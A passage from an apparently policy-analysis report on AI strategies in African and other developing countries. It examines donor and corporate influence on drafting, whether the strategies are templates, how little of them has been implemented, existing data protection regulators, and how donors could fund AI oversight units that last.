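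UNESCO and UNDP also avoid ranking countries, which probably makes governments more willing to be frank. But a government that does nothing then has no grade to lose. Benin's government could boast about nearing WHO's level 3, but only about having taken part when it came to AI readiness.

### Aid agencies, exporters and companies

Aid agencies from individual countries work more closely on the text of AI strategies, as GIZ did in Ghana and Rwanda. Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, says in Techpoint Africa's *Africa’s AI policy* that staff from agencies in countries such as Germany and France take part in policymaking, bring knowledge, and put forward their own countries' interests and experience. British aid in this field has gone more to research, through AI for Development, a programme Britain funds with Canada.

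Private donors can fund UNESCO's help with national AI strategies. Zimbabwe's government launched an AI strategy in March 2026, after an AI readiness assessment and with technical assistance from UNESCO. An American foundation paid for that assistance, according to *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, an essay in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The essay also criticises the strategy for having no clear budget or domestic funding.

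Nigeria is the best-known case of company involvement. According to Just Security, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop where the strategy took shape, and Google separately committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting its implementation. A report by Google, which sells cloud services, recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", and the government described its strategy as "consistent with" that report.

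The essay argues that firms a government will have to regulate should not help write the framework for regulating them. The two roles do overlap, but the essay does not show that Google changed any particular rule. Companies know things about their products that officials need to learn, and ministries everywhere consult them. Showing regulatory capture would require comparing drafts from before and after the workshop, or finding a safeguard that officials dropped.

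The United States and China have larger offers, though neither consists mainly of help with strategies. In a July 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications. China's government published a plan for building AI skills abroad in September 2024 and promised developing countries ten training programmes and seminars by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

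These offers matter for oversight because a purchase can settle questions that a strategy leaves open. If a ministry buys a complete system, the contract may determine where the data sits, who can examine the software and what happens when it fails. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), based on work with eleven countries and territories, found that procurement offices, vendor contracts and the informal choices of civil servants determine many of the most important matters. A foreign partner can therefore influence AI governance without commenting on a strategy.

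Meanwhile, ordinary aid has been shrinking. Aid from the OECD's main donor countries fell by about 7 percent in 2024 after inflation, and in mid-2025 the OECD projected a further drop of 9 to 17 percent that year. The United States closed USAID in July 2025. An agency with less money can still afford an assessment and a few workshops, but will find it harder to pay for several years of work with a regulator. The cuts may therefore shift assistance further towards producing documents.

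### Are the strategies templates?

Critics often say that African AI strategies are template documents, meaning plans whose structure and content follow an outside model more than the country's own problems, budget and institutions.

The best available test of similarity between national AI strategies is a text analysis by Antoine and Chalmers in *How countries write their AI futures*, published in the LSE Business Review. They scored the latest flagship strategy from each of 56 countries on how much weight it gave to ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, then grouped countries with similar scores. If governments simply followed an American, European or Chinese model, the groups should have formed around those three powers.

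The United States shared a group with Australia and Britain, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia and Moldova. China was in a group with India, Japan, Estonia and Peru. EU members were split, with France and Germany in one group and Italy, Sweden and Denmark in another. A small fourth group, which said little about any of the themes, contained Finland, the United Arab Emirates, Jamaica and Malawi.

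The result is strong evidence against three blocs, but weaker evidence about templates. Antoine and Chalmers measured how much attention each strategy gave to each theme, so they would not have noticed if two governments had copied the same list of institutions but one wrote more about farming and the other more about ports. They also did not compare strategies written with outside help to those written without it.

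A country's place on the map also depends on which document the paper uses. The paper uses the United States' 2025 action plan and notes that the country's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put it elsewhere. It also counts a Malawian strategy, although officials in Malawi were still collecting advice for the national strategy in July 2026.

Researchers at George Mason University reached a different conclusion. They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that often occur together, on a large collection of national AI policies, and reported that "familiar clusters and regions" formed around similar policies. The disagreement is not surprising, since the two teams used different documents and methods, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

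GIZ and The Future Society helped both Ghana and Rwanda with their AI strategies, but the two plans had quite different purposes. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye of University College Dublin studied how the two governments made their policies, and Techpoint Africa summarised the findings. Rwanda's government, mindful of the genocide, treated control of data as a matter of national security and chose its foreign partners cautiously. Ghana's government wanted to attract investors and was more open to outside help.

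Yet both governments planned a Responsible AI Office, and Ghana intended its office to follow foreign examples. This suggests that national politics shapes a strategy's goals, while its institutions come from a shared set of ideas. Two countries are too few to establish this, and both could have good reasons to need similar offices. But this explanation would account for why Antoine and Chalmers found so much variety in themes while critics keep noticing the same proposals.

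Leaving out a local problem is a stronger sign that a plan follows a template. Just Security's example is the African Union's continental AI strategy, which does not mention the people who label data and moderate content for foreign AI companies. Doctors had by then diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 Kenyan workers who had labelled disturbing material or done similar work for a contractor. A strategy based on Africa's own experience of AI would probably have included such workers, since rich countries employ far fewer people in these jobs. The omission does not prove copying, because governments that want contracts for this work also have a reason not to mention these workers.

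### The case for borrowing

Governments in rich countries also look abroad for ideas. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), published by the Clingendael institute in The Hague, looks for lessons in the British, Danish, French and Singaporean strategies. A small ministry with few AI specialists has even more to gain from reading what others have tried. Firms that sell in several countries also find similar rules easier to follow.

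Nigeria's data protection rules show both the benefit and the risk of copying foreign law. Its 2019 regulation followed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation closely, sometimes almost word for word. The copied text changed some behaviour. According to Techpoint Africa, Nigerian companies began to pay more attention to personal data, and a small industry of compliance consultants appeared.

Nigeria's first version of the European data protection law borrowed its definitions and rights but left out much of what makes it effective. The Nigerian version had weaker penalties, no duty to report data breaches and no safeguards for automated decisions. A more faithful copy might have worked better, although the usual complaint about templates is that countries copy them too closely. Nigeria has since passed a full Data Protection Act, so the first version may also have been a useful start.

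Shilongo suggested that governments copy the European process as well. EU consultations can last up to six months, and she thought the one-month periods common in African policymaking were too short for ordinary people to take part. Longer consultations would address a real weakness, but they don't ensure that a government acts on the result. Guinea's government consulted the public on its poverty strategy and then carried out little of it.

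Borrowing from other AI strategies is least risky for definitions, technical standards and lists of questions to ask a supplier, and riskier for decisions about which ministry should lead, which uses of AI to inspect first and how to pay for inspectors. Kerry and Mishra (2026) argue in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* that countries should strengthen what they already do well and treat AI as part of existing industries. By that advice, Namibia's plan should differ from Ghana's because the two countries have different economies and regulators. Namibia's research commission already regulates biosafety and could use that experience if the government asked it to oversee AI.

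### The incentives compared with those of PRSPs

A government's temptation to settle for a document depends on what it gains from the document, what the document costs to produce and whether anyone checks afterwards. AI strategies differ from PRSPs in all three respects.

| | PRSPs | Assisted AI strategies | Effect on the chance of a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Debt relief and cheap loans | No debt relief | Less likely |
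| Other rewards | Some standing with donors | Reputation and hopes of investment | More likely |
| Approval | Boards of the World Bank and IMF | None abroad | Less likely, but the plan is easier to ignore |
| Those the plan would regulate | Mostly the government's own spending | Foreign firms, some of which help with the plan | More likely on oversight |
| Donors' interests | Repayment and economic reform | Also sales of AI products | More likely with one dominant supplier |
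| Speed of the subject | Slow | Fast | More likely |

The biggest difference is that governments don't get debt relief for writing AI strategies. Guinea's government had a reason to write a poverty reduction strategy even if it didn't intend to follow it, because debt relief depended on having one. A government loses nothing by declining to write an AI strategy, so those that write one should, on average, be more committed to it.

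However, outside help also means the government needs less effort to produce the document. In the earlier invented example, a form target took 2 units of effort, and a government preferred it to a function target only if donors rewarded it with more than 6. Suppose an outside partner now pays for the consultant and the workshops, so that the form target takes the government only 0.5 units of effort. The function target is still worth 12 − 8 = 4, so the government will now choose the document for any reward above 4.5, down from 6.

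The effect is larger for a weak government, which has an even chance of meeting the function target and so expects to lose 2 by trying. When the document cost 2 and earned 1, the government's best choice was to do nothing. At a cost of 0.5, it gains 0.5 by accepting. Free drafting could therefore bring in the governments least able to carry out the resulting strategies.

The most likely reward for publishing an AI strategy is a better reputation. UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation* describes the president launching the strategy alongside the UN's senior representative. Leaders get this attention at the launch, whatever happens later. Investors may also look for a strategy with familiar headings as a sign that the government is open to business. They would have a stronger effect if they refused to invest without a working regulator,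 as UN vaccine buyers in effect refuse to buy without one.

No foreign board approves an AI strategy, so officials need not write it to please staff in Washington. That should leave more room for local priorities such as Rwanda's emphasis on security, which a standard checklist could have squeezed out. The drawback is that nobody can delay a loan if a government misses a deadline in its AI strategy, as Ghana's did. PRSP governments had to explain each year which targets they had missed, and a late report could hold up a loan.

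Buiter complained that business had too small a part in many PRSPs. In AI strategies, business may have too large a part, at least where large foreign firms are concerned. A company that helps with a strategy gains from chapters on skills, cloud computing and wider use of AI, but little from one on inspections. It can influence the strategy without openly opposing oversight, by offering money and expertise for the other chapters, which will then be longer and better prepared. Local software firms and the people whom AI systems assess seldom have staff to send to help with the drafting.

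Donor governments also had commercial interests during the PRSP years, but the lenders were not selling a product whose use the strategy would govern. An exporting country can now advise a government on AI policy and also sell it the systems that the policy covers. If one supplier dominates, its preferences may become the template. Competition between suppliers helps a government bargain, and African governments have tried to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing, according to GIGA, a German research institute. Bargaining works best for a government that already knows what it wants, as Albania's did when it rewrote its poverty strategy.

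AI changes so quickly that few ministries can develop their own approach before the technology moves on, which makes borrowing more attractive. It also makes the borrowed text go out of date sooner. In its 2026 worksheet, the OECD already asks about safeguards for AI agents, which can act with little supervision. A strategy could need rewriting every two or three years, which would give consultants steady work. A new edition may not contain new ideas, since Ghana's government has already produced a second strategy with the same mission statement as the first. A regulator with a general power to examine any software a ministry uses could deal with agents without waiting for another strategy.

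## How much of the assisted AI strategies has been put into practice?

Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia each planned a new public body to promote the responsible use of AI. As of April 2026, none had opened, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). A body that has not opened fails all four tests for a working oversight body. But some governments can still be closer than others to passing them, and an existing regulator may be doing the work in the meantime.

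Sources disagree about when the strategies began, so it is hard to say how late an office is. Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, dates Rwanda's AI policy to 2019. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates it to 2022, and Chowdhury and Das say it was approved in April 2023. The OECD's table also lists Zimbabwe as adopting a strategy in 2023 and again in 2026. The fairest starting point is the day a government approved or launched the text, since a draft does not commit anyone to act.

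### Ghana starts again

Ghana's cabinet approved the country's second AI strategy in February 2026, according to Citi Newsroom (2026), two months before the president launched it. The text is dated December 2025, but parts of it seem to be older. In the action plan, Ghana's Ministry of Communication schedules AI training for teachers and the first survey of skills shortages for 2025, which ended before the cabinet approved the plan.

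In the new text, the Responsible AI Office has become a Responsible AI Authority, and the government again promises to establish it within the first year. Counting from the launch, that deadline is April 2027, which has not yet passed. The ministry suggests that the Data Protection Commission could host the authority until it can operate on its own. Officials would then evaluate it over three years, aiming to turn it into a full commission.

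The ministry lists six first tasks for the authority: preparing an agenda for new laws, coordinating ministries and companies, checking the strategy's progress every quarter, estimating the size of AI markets, following up studies such as UNESCO's readiness assessment, and taking part in international forums. None of the six involves examining an AI system that a ministry or company uses. The authority would also lead some of the strategy's projects, so it could be reporting on its own work. It might pass the tests for budget and staff without ever making a decision about a particular system.

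The authority's role may also overlap with that of a National AI Office. Jerry John Kponyo, a professor who helped develop the strategy, said at the launch that the communications ministry would get this office as well, according to Modern Ghana's *President unveils $270m national AI strategy*. In the strategy, the office oversees AI policy, implementation and coordination between ministries, which is most of what the authority is supposed to do.

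A legal mandate would most likely come from an Emerging Technologies Bill. The minister said at the launch that his ministry was working on the bill, according to the state news agency's *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* (GNA, 2026). In June, Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng still called the authority "proposed" in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026).

The government has found money for AI but has not visibly funded the authority. At the launch, President Mahama announced $250 million for a computing centre and $20 million to carry out the strategy in the short to medium term. By October the minister was describing $20 million as seed money for an AI fund. If this is the same money, it will go to AI projects and not to the authority.

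On 12 November the finance minister presented the 2027 budget, which includes $300 million over two years for a National AI Centre and better rural mobile networks, according to B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026). The centre would offer shared computing, secure data storage, laboratories, training and model testing, according to Ghanamma's *2027 Budget* (2026). A regulator could use the centre to test models, but the centre could not compel anyone to bring one in. The news reports mention no money for the authority, but they could easily have missed a small line for salaries, so the budget itself would be better evidence.

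### A customs system without a working appeal

The government began using AI in decisions about the public before the authority was in place. In February 2026 the Ghana Revenue Authority introduced software called Publican AI at the port of Tema. It compares the values that importers declare with international trade data and flags suspicious ones before the goods clear customs. Boateng wrote that customs revenue had risen from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks.

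Importers could not find out how officials had arrived at a value. All disputes went to a secretariat in Accra that sat twice a week, so an importer with a problem on Monday waited until Thursday for a hearing. In April a coalition of freight and trade groups went on strike over the lack of a working appeals process. Some traders may simply have disliked paying duty on the full value of their goods, but quick hearings would have helped separate those complaints from the justified ones.

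An oversight body with real powers could have made the revenue authority explain its valuations and set a deadline for appeals. Such a body might also have had support, which biosafety authorities usually lacked, because Ghana's importers are an organised group with money at stake. But the finance ministry would have to pay for a body that might slow a new source of revenue.

### Plans with a price but little money

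Rwanda's government estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years. By 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent. The policy was new that year, but even if the cost were spread evenly, the first year would have needed $15.3 million, and the government had raised 8 percent of that. Chowdhury and Das still used the 2023 figure in April 2026, which suggests that the government had not published a newer one. It may have raised much more since.

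Rwanda's government also divided the work. According to Kimumwe, the Responsible AI Office in the ICT ministry is to put the policy into effect, the utilities regulator is to write ethical guidelines, and the cyber security authority oversees data protection. Kimumwe worries that splitting responsibilities leads to conflict and confusion. However, the OECD lists national AI ethics guidelines among Rwanda's achievements, so work on the rules went ahead while the office stayed closed, and the split may have helped.

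Kenya's government launched its strategy in March 2025 and estimated its cost at 152 billion shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year. Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget. The ICT sector received 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Even if all of this counted towards the strategy, it would cover 28 percent of one year's cost.

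The government may be acting even without a budget line, as with the national plans against drug-resistant infections. Kenya's strategy also calls for better digital infrastructure and skills, to be funded partly by private investment. Ministries and companies argue for broadband in the budget round, but a team of AI inspectors that does not yet exist has no such backing.

The team would not need much money. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that Brazil's government has allotted less than half of one percent of its $4.25 billion AI plan to oversight and governance. Half of one percent would be about $21 million, which could pay a lot of inspectors. A small sum that arrives every year is worth more to a regulator than a large share of an unfunded plan.

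### Old promises and new ones

Indonesia's government launched an AI strategy in 2020 with plans extending to 2045. Almost six years later, the ethics council planned in the strategy still did not exist. In 2024 the country suffered a major breach of its national data centre. At the same time, the authorities were introducing facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework, which an ethics council might have questioned.

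Bangladesh's policy, from early 2026, is much more ambitious. The government proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk AI, and an independent oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. It is too early to call any of this a failure, but Chowdhury and Das expect trouble because new agencies in Bangladesh start with officials on loan from other ministries. They think one of the seven, a data governance authority, will probably begin with about a dozen people, few of whom know anything about machine learning. If all seven started that way, ministries would have to lend more than 80 officials.

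Zambia's government took a more modest route. In November 2024 it launched an AI strategy for 2024 to 2026, with technical assistance from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and the US aid agency. The strategy proposes a National AI Council to advise the government. It makes the existing telecoms and ICT regulator responsible for regulating AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa. That regulator already has staff, but a strategy is not a law, so a company could question the regulator's authority over AI. The same researchers thought Zambia's timetable unrealistic and asked how the government would enforce AI rules when it had struggled to enforce its Data Protection Act.

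### The regulators that already exist

Zambia, like most African countries, has a data protection law. About 36 of Africa's 54 countries had formal rules, according to Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa*, and Kimumwe counts 40 with laws. Many of these laws, including Nigeria's, borrow a good deal from Europe's. An AI system that scores benefit claimants or borrowers uses personal data, so a data protection authority may already have the power to examine it.

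Some of the laws deal directly with automated decisions. Ethiopia's 2024 law requires employers to tell staff when software makes decisions about them. It also gives people the right to contest decisions made by software alone and to ask for a human to intervene, according to Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. Ethiopian officials can act on such complaints without an AI law.

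The authorities are often weak, however. Kimumwe writes that the laws often provide no clear way of funding the regulator, and that they put it under a political appointee instead of making it answer to parliament. A commissioner who depends on a minister for both money and a job will find it hard to investigate that minister's department. This matters more for AI than for most technologies, because governments are among its main users.

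Ghana's Data Protection Commission shows that enforcement is missing. In April 2026 it endorsed a joint statement by privacy regulators from several countries on AI-generated images, which Rainbow Radio reported as *DPC Ghana joins global enforcement effort on privacy risks in AI-generated content* (2026). Signing a statement is not enforcement, however. A month earlier, the government had announced a new data protection bill that would cover AI, according to GNA's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026). The chairman of parliament's ICT committee supported it because the country needed "the power to enforce penalties for violations", as Ghana's Telecoms Chamber quoted him.

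In the new strategy, the ministry recommends turning the commission into an authority with regional offices and creating permanent civil service grades for data protection officers. Permanent posts would remain after a donor's project ends. The strategy would help the commission more directly than the public, which would benefit through the new authority.

Kenya and Nigeria have gone further. Kenya's data protection commissioner, who works under a 2019 law, fined a digital lender and others in 2023. The office also acted against Worldcoin, which gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. After a Kenyan civil society group brought a case, the High Court ordered the company in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. Nigeria's commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 over targeted advertising, and the two sides later settled.

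These are real decisions against foreign technology companies, and the closest that either country's regulator has come to AI in its best-known cases. Worldcoin's scanners and Meta's advertising both rely on machine learning, but the disputes were over whether people had properly agreed to the use of their data. Neither regulator had to assess whether a system's judgements were accurate or fair, which takes different skills and usually requires access to the system.

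Few people in the developing world have done that work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, and no fully published audit from Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in showing that more are needed. Regulators may also have examined systems without publishing the results, but that would do little for the people those systems make decisions about.

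Eticas's own experience suggests that regulators lack laws requiring audit results to be published and acted on. In 2019 and 2020 it audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk. The auditors concluded that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. The report went to its recipient in March 2020 and has never been published. The government had paid enough attention to the problem to allow an audit, but no law required it or anyone else to publish the result or act on it.

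The table applies the four tests to the bodies in eight countries. For Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, it uses the data protection authority because that is the body with a basis in law.

| Country and body | Legal mandate | Domestic budget line | Own staff | Decisions about AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana: Responsible AI Authority | Not yet | None reported for 2027 | No | None |
| Rwanda: Responsible AI Office | Policy only | Unclear | Not open in April 2026 | None |
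| Indonesia: AI Ethics Council | No | No | No | None |
| Bangladesh: seven proposed bodies | Not yet | Unclear | Not yet | None |
| Zambia: ICT regulator | For AI, strategy only | Unclear | Yes | None known |
| Egypt: data protection authority | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Kenya: data protection commissioner | Yes | None for the AI strategy | Yes | Indirect (Worldcoin) |
| Nigeria: data protection commission | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Indirect (Meta) |

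The bodies that pass the most tests are older regulators with a law and a staff, not those that governments created in their AI strategies. These regulators acted on a complaint or a scandal without waiting for a strategy. Many cells in the table's budget column are marked "unclear". Governments announce strategies with ceremonies, but finding out what a regulator spends requires searching budget documents, and a regulator marked "unclear" may be well or poorly funded.

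### New laws or old regulators?

In March 2026, officials from 12 African countries discussed this question at a workshop in Nairobi, which the OECD organised with French and British aid officials and Kenya's ICT ministry co-hosted. The OECD concluded that most African countries have regulators with relevant powers, including data protection and telecoms authorities, but that few of these regulators can assess the risks of an AI system. Coordination between ministries was at an early stage. The OECD advised that where regulators are weak, enforcing existing laws better may achieve more than setting up new institutions.

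Kimumwe partly disagrees. He thinks countries need laws written specifically for AI, along with clearer mandates and guaranteed money for oversight bodies. The dispute in Tema partly supports his view. Valuing a company's cargo may involve no personal data, so a data protection authority might have no right to intervene. An AI law could fill that gap, but so could an ordinary rule requiring the revenue authority to give reasons and hear appeals within a fixed time.

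The OECD's advice seems better for the next few years. A new law takes time to pass and then needs a regulator to enforce it, whereas Kenya's commissioner can already open investigations. Many of the workshop's participants run the ministries that would receive the extra money, which gave them a reason to favour existing regulators, but the enforcement record in Kenya and Nigeria also supports the OECD's advice.

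The OECD's list of what governments have done since adopting a strategy also suggests where their effort has gone. It includes skills and AI literacy programmes in eight countries, such as Ghana's One Million Coders and Kenya's national AI curriculum, but lists only two countries, Egypt and Rwanda, under AI governance frameworks. The OECD selected examples rather than counting everything, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

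### The same pattern in 135 countries

For the Global Index on Responsible AI, researchers in 135 countries answered detailed questionnaires about what their governments had done between November 2023 and September 2025. The questionnaires covered 17 topics, including children's rights, public procurement, and ways for people to challenge a decision. The researchers recorded 376 laws, policies and strategies. A little over half of the countries, 73, had a national AI policy or equivalent.

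Adams and colleagues then checked whether governments had taken any action on each topic their frameworks covered. They found evidence of action in 55 percent of cases worldwide and in 45 percent of cases in developing countries. This is a generous measure, because a single training course counts as action.

The types of action are more revealing. The researchers found evidence of implementation to examine in 104 countries with at least one active framework.

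| What governments had done | Countries | Share of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Training courses and workshops | 70 | 67% |
| Independent oversight bodies | 28 | 27% |
| Standards or certification | 23 | 22% |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 22 | 21% |
| Advisory groups with outside members | 16 | 15% |

Governments were two and a half times as likely to have run a training course as to have an independent oversight body. Buch and colleagues would probably have expected this, because a workshop is cheap, easy to count and unlikely to upset anyone. In a foreword to the Index, Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, put part of the blame on funders like his own. He wrote that they keep supporting work that is "measurable, fundable, and less contested", such as literacy campaigns, and are slower to pay for oversight. Training may also come first for a good reason, since a regulator needs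 people who understand the technology. The Index does not show whether the courses had any effect.

Governments have also been stricter with companies than with themselves. Only 18 percent of countries had a framework requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, the lowest figure for any topic, and 26 percent had one on buying AI fairly and accountably. A disclosure rule would be particularly useful in countries with few inspectors, because journalists and the people affected could then help check how those algorithms are used.

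Frameworks in developing countries also have less legal force. When they covered a topic, they did so without a binding rule 78 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in developed countries. Dhar attributes this to weak bargaining power, because governments cannot easily set rules for suppliers they depend on. Robert Opp of UNDP, in another foreword, stresses money, infrastructure and technical skill. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains why Peru's government issued a binding and fairly comprehensive AI decree in September 2025.

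The richer countries' lead also owes less to their national governments than it appears to. Between the first and second editions of the Index, researchers recorded 76 cases in which a country gained binding rules on a topic. The EU AI Act, a single law for all EU members, accounted for 51 of them. Most of the gains therefore came through an outside body that can compel its members, and African governments have no such body above them. The EU had played the same role when Eastern European countries built biosafety regulators while joining it.

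The Index's researchers relied on public evidence, so they will have missed unpublicised work and may have scored governments with good websites too highly. Their data ends before Ghana's second strategy and Bangladesh's policy. British and Canadian aid paid for most of the Index, and Britain also supported Ghana's strategy, but the results do not make donors look good.

### Are the strategies simply too young?

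The OECD lists 17 African countries as having adopted an AI strategy, and nine of them adopted their first in 2024 or later. Evaluators waited nine years before assessing what had become of biosafety frameworks. By that standard, it is too soon to judge the strategies of Kenya or Nigeria, and far too soon to judge Bangladesh's.

Rich governments have been slow as well. The EU AI Act gave all 27 member states until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, but only eight had formally done so, according to Chowdhury and Das. The organisations writing the technical standards that companies will need also missed their deadline. These delays happened even though the EU had advantages such as a data protection law in force since 2018 and a central AI Office with about 140 staff. So a delay in setting up an AI office does not prove that a government wanted only a strategy document.

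Still, EU member states have a legal duty to name an enforcer, and the European Commission can take those that are late to court. Most only have to give the job to an existing regulator, while Ghana's government has to create a new one. Ghana's government made its promise to nobody in particular, and when it missed the first deadline, it could set another. Meanwhile, Europeans who thought an AI system had treated them unfairly could complain to a data protection authority with the power to issue large fines.

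The oldest strategies are not all the furthest along, so newness is probably not the main obstacle. Time seems to help where a government was already committed. Egypt adopted its strategy in 2020 and updated it in 2025, and it now has an AI governance framework, a data protection authority and an Arabic language model in use in public offices. Indonesia's strategy also dates from 2020, but the body it called for has not appeared. Even in Egypt, most of the activity consists of building and using AI, and there is little public evidence of officials stopping or correcting a system.

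Chowdhury and Das think the cause is mostly structural. They cite the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries. Middle-income countries trail high-income ones by more than 40 percentage points on its measure of how well governments can put regulation into practice. Structural problems must be part of the cause, but the example of Ghana's medicines regulator suggests they are not all of it.

### What nobody has compared

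None of this shows whether outside help made the strategies better or worse. No published study appears to compare governments that had help with an AI strategy with similar governments that did not. The cases here cannot answer the question either, because they drew attention for being unfinished. Chowdhury and Das name GIZ and UNESCO as partners of Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh but not of Indonesia, which wrote its strategy before UNESCO offered a readiness assessment. Indonesia's council is missing too, which is a reason not to blame the advisers for every absent office, but one country is too few for a proper comparison.

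Comparing assisted and unassisted strategies properly would be difficult, because most poor countries with a strategy had some help and most countries that wrote one alone are richer. Any difference might therefore come from income. Governments that ask for help may also be keener than those that don't, or less able to manage without it.

Researchers could start with the Global Index, which covered 130 countries in both of its editions. They could record who helped each government with its strategy, when, and with what, then compare how the assisted and unassisted countries changed between editions, as Drake and colleagues did for laboratories that received British money. Advisers can raise the number of frameworks by themselves, so researchers would need a better measure. The number of staff on a regulator's own payroll and the number of AI systems it has examined would be harder to inflate.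 Few governments publish either figure, but a donor paying for a strategy could ask for both.

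## How can outside help be arranged so that an oversight body outlasts it?

Donors who want a regulator to outlast their aid must decide where its inspectors will work, who will pay them, what counts as success, and how freely officials can change the plan. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from aid to finance ministries, courts and regulators of other technologies, and it is much stronger for some choices than for others.

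### An existing regulator or a new office

An AI unit inside an existing data protection authority starts with a law, a payroll and a building. A new office must wait for all three, as Ghana's still does. Officials at the OECD's Nairobi workshop heard advice to strengthen existing regulators, and Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, cite other research that recommends the same.

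A new body would not necessarily have stronger powers. Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 would set up a society to promote ethical AI and would require licences for the technology. Okolo and Raji report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that critics thought the bill lacked effective means of enforcement.

The main objection to placing the unit in a data protection commission is that data protection law may not cover software that values cargo, a gap exposed by the dispute in Tema. An agreement with the revenue authority could let the unit's staff inspect such software under that authority's powers. The commission might also assign its AI specialists to ordinary registrations, so the unit needs its own head and its own line in the accounts. If the commissioner owes the job to a minister whose systems need inspecting, the national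 audit office may be a better host, because auditors already examine ministries.

The case for an existing regulator is strong where that regulator functions, but where it barely functions, a donor would be asking a weak organisation to take on even more work, a mistake that Pritchett and his co-authors called "premature load bearing".

### Salaries in the budget before the launch

A finance ministry can easily ignore a regulator that appears only in a strategy. IMF and World Bank staff admitted in 2004 that PRSPs were "often a wish list with little prioritization", which made them hard to turn into annual budgets. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the IMF's Role in Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers* (2004) found lasting arrangements for consultation taking shape in only a few countries, where they developed around the annual budget. Biosafety frameworks had the same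 weakness, since most of the countries evaluators sampled had no secure domestic funding for them.

A donor could therefore ask the government to create the inspectors' posts in its budget before the launch. But a finance minister has little reason to pay for an untested unit, and a very poor country may not have the money. A gradual handover helps with both problems.

In this hypothetical example, a data protection authority sets up a 12-person AI unit. Each post costs $25,000 a year, so the unit costs $300,000 a year. The government's share of that cost rises by a quarter each year.

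| Year | Government's share | Government pays | Donors pay | Posts the government funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 | $300,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | $75,000 | $225,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 50% | $150,000 | $150,000 | 6 |
| 4 | 75% | $225,000 | $75,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | $300,000 | $0 | 12 |
| Total | | $750,000 | $750,000 | |

In year 1 the budget line holds only donor money, but it already lists the posts, so the finance ministry knows what it will owe. A stricter donor could insist that the government pay at least one salary from the start. The unit costs $1.5 million over five years, or 2 percent of what Rwanda's government expected its AI policy to cost.

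Suppose donors spend the same $750,000 on a national strategy and seven new bodies, the number Bangladesh's government has proposed. The strategy costs $150,000, roughly what UNEP spent drafting a biosafety framework in one country. The remaining $600,000 pays for three people in each body, or 21 people who together cost $525,000 a year.

| | AI unit | Strategy and seven bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Donors spend | $750,000 | $750,000 |
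| Staff | 12 | 21 |
| Donor money lasts | 4 years | Just under 14 months |
| Government's extra yearly cost when donors stop | $75,000 | $525,000 |
| Legal powers at the start | Existing data protection law | None until parliament acts |

The second programme employs more people, but each body needs a director and someone to run the office, which leaves about one person in each to do inspections. The donors' money could also run out before parliament has passed the laws. If it does, the government will have a strategy, seven bodies that exist only in name, and costs of more than half a million dollars a year.

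The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a donor with a plan for seven bodies could fund one of them properly. It also leaves out training, computers and legal costs. The result depends on $25,000 being a normal civil service salary in the country. If donors paid inspectors double to attract good people, the bill in year 5 would be $600,000, and the government would probably cut either the pay or the posts.

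Gradual handover also limits what donors can lose. If the government fails to pay its $75,000 in year 2, donors can stop after spending $300,000. They would have to monitor staffing across the whole authority, though, because a government could meet its share by moving three people over from ordinary data protection work.

No published trial has tested a declining subsidy for an AI regulator. The evidence that unfunded bodies do little is much stronger than the evidence that a declining subsidy leads governments to take over the funding.

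### What to count

A donor could count the complaints the AI unit decides and the systems it inspects, instead of checking that the unit has opened. These counts are still action targets, but they come much closer to measuring whether the unit works.

A unit that needs 16 inspections a year could game the count by inspecting 16 tourism chatbots and leaving the police's facial recognition alone. It could also dismiss difficult complaints quickly to raise the number decided. Donors and the regulator could therefore agree before the year starts on a few high-stakes systems that the unit must examine, and an outsider could reopen a random sample of closed complaints afterwards.

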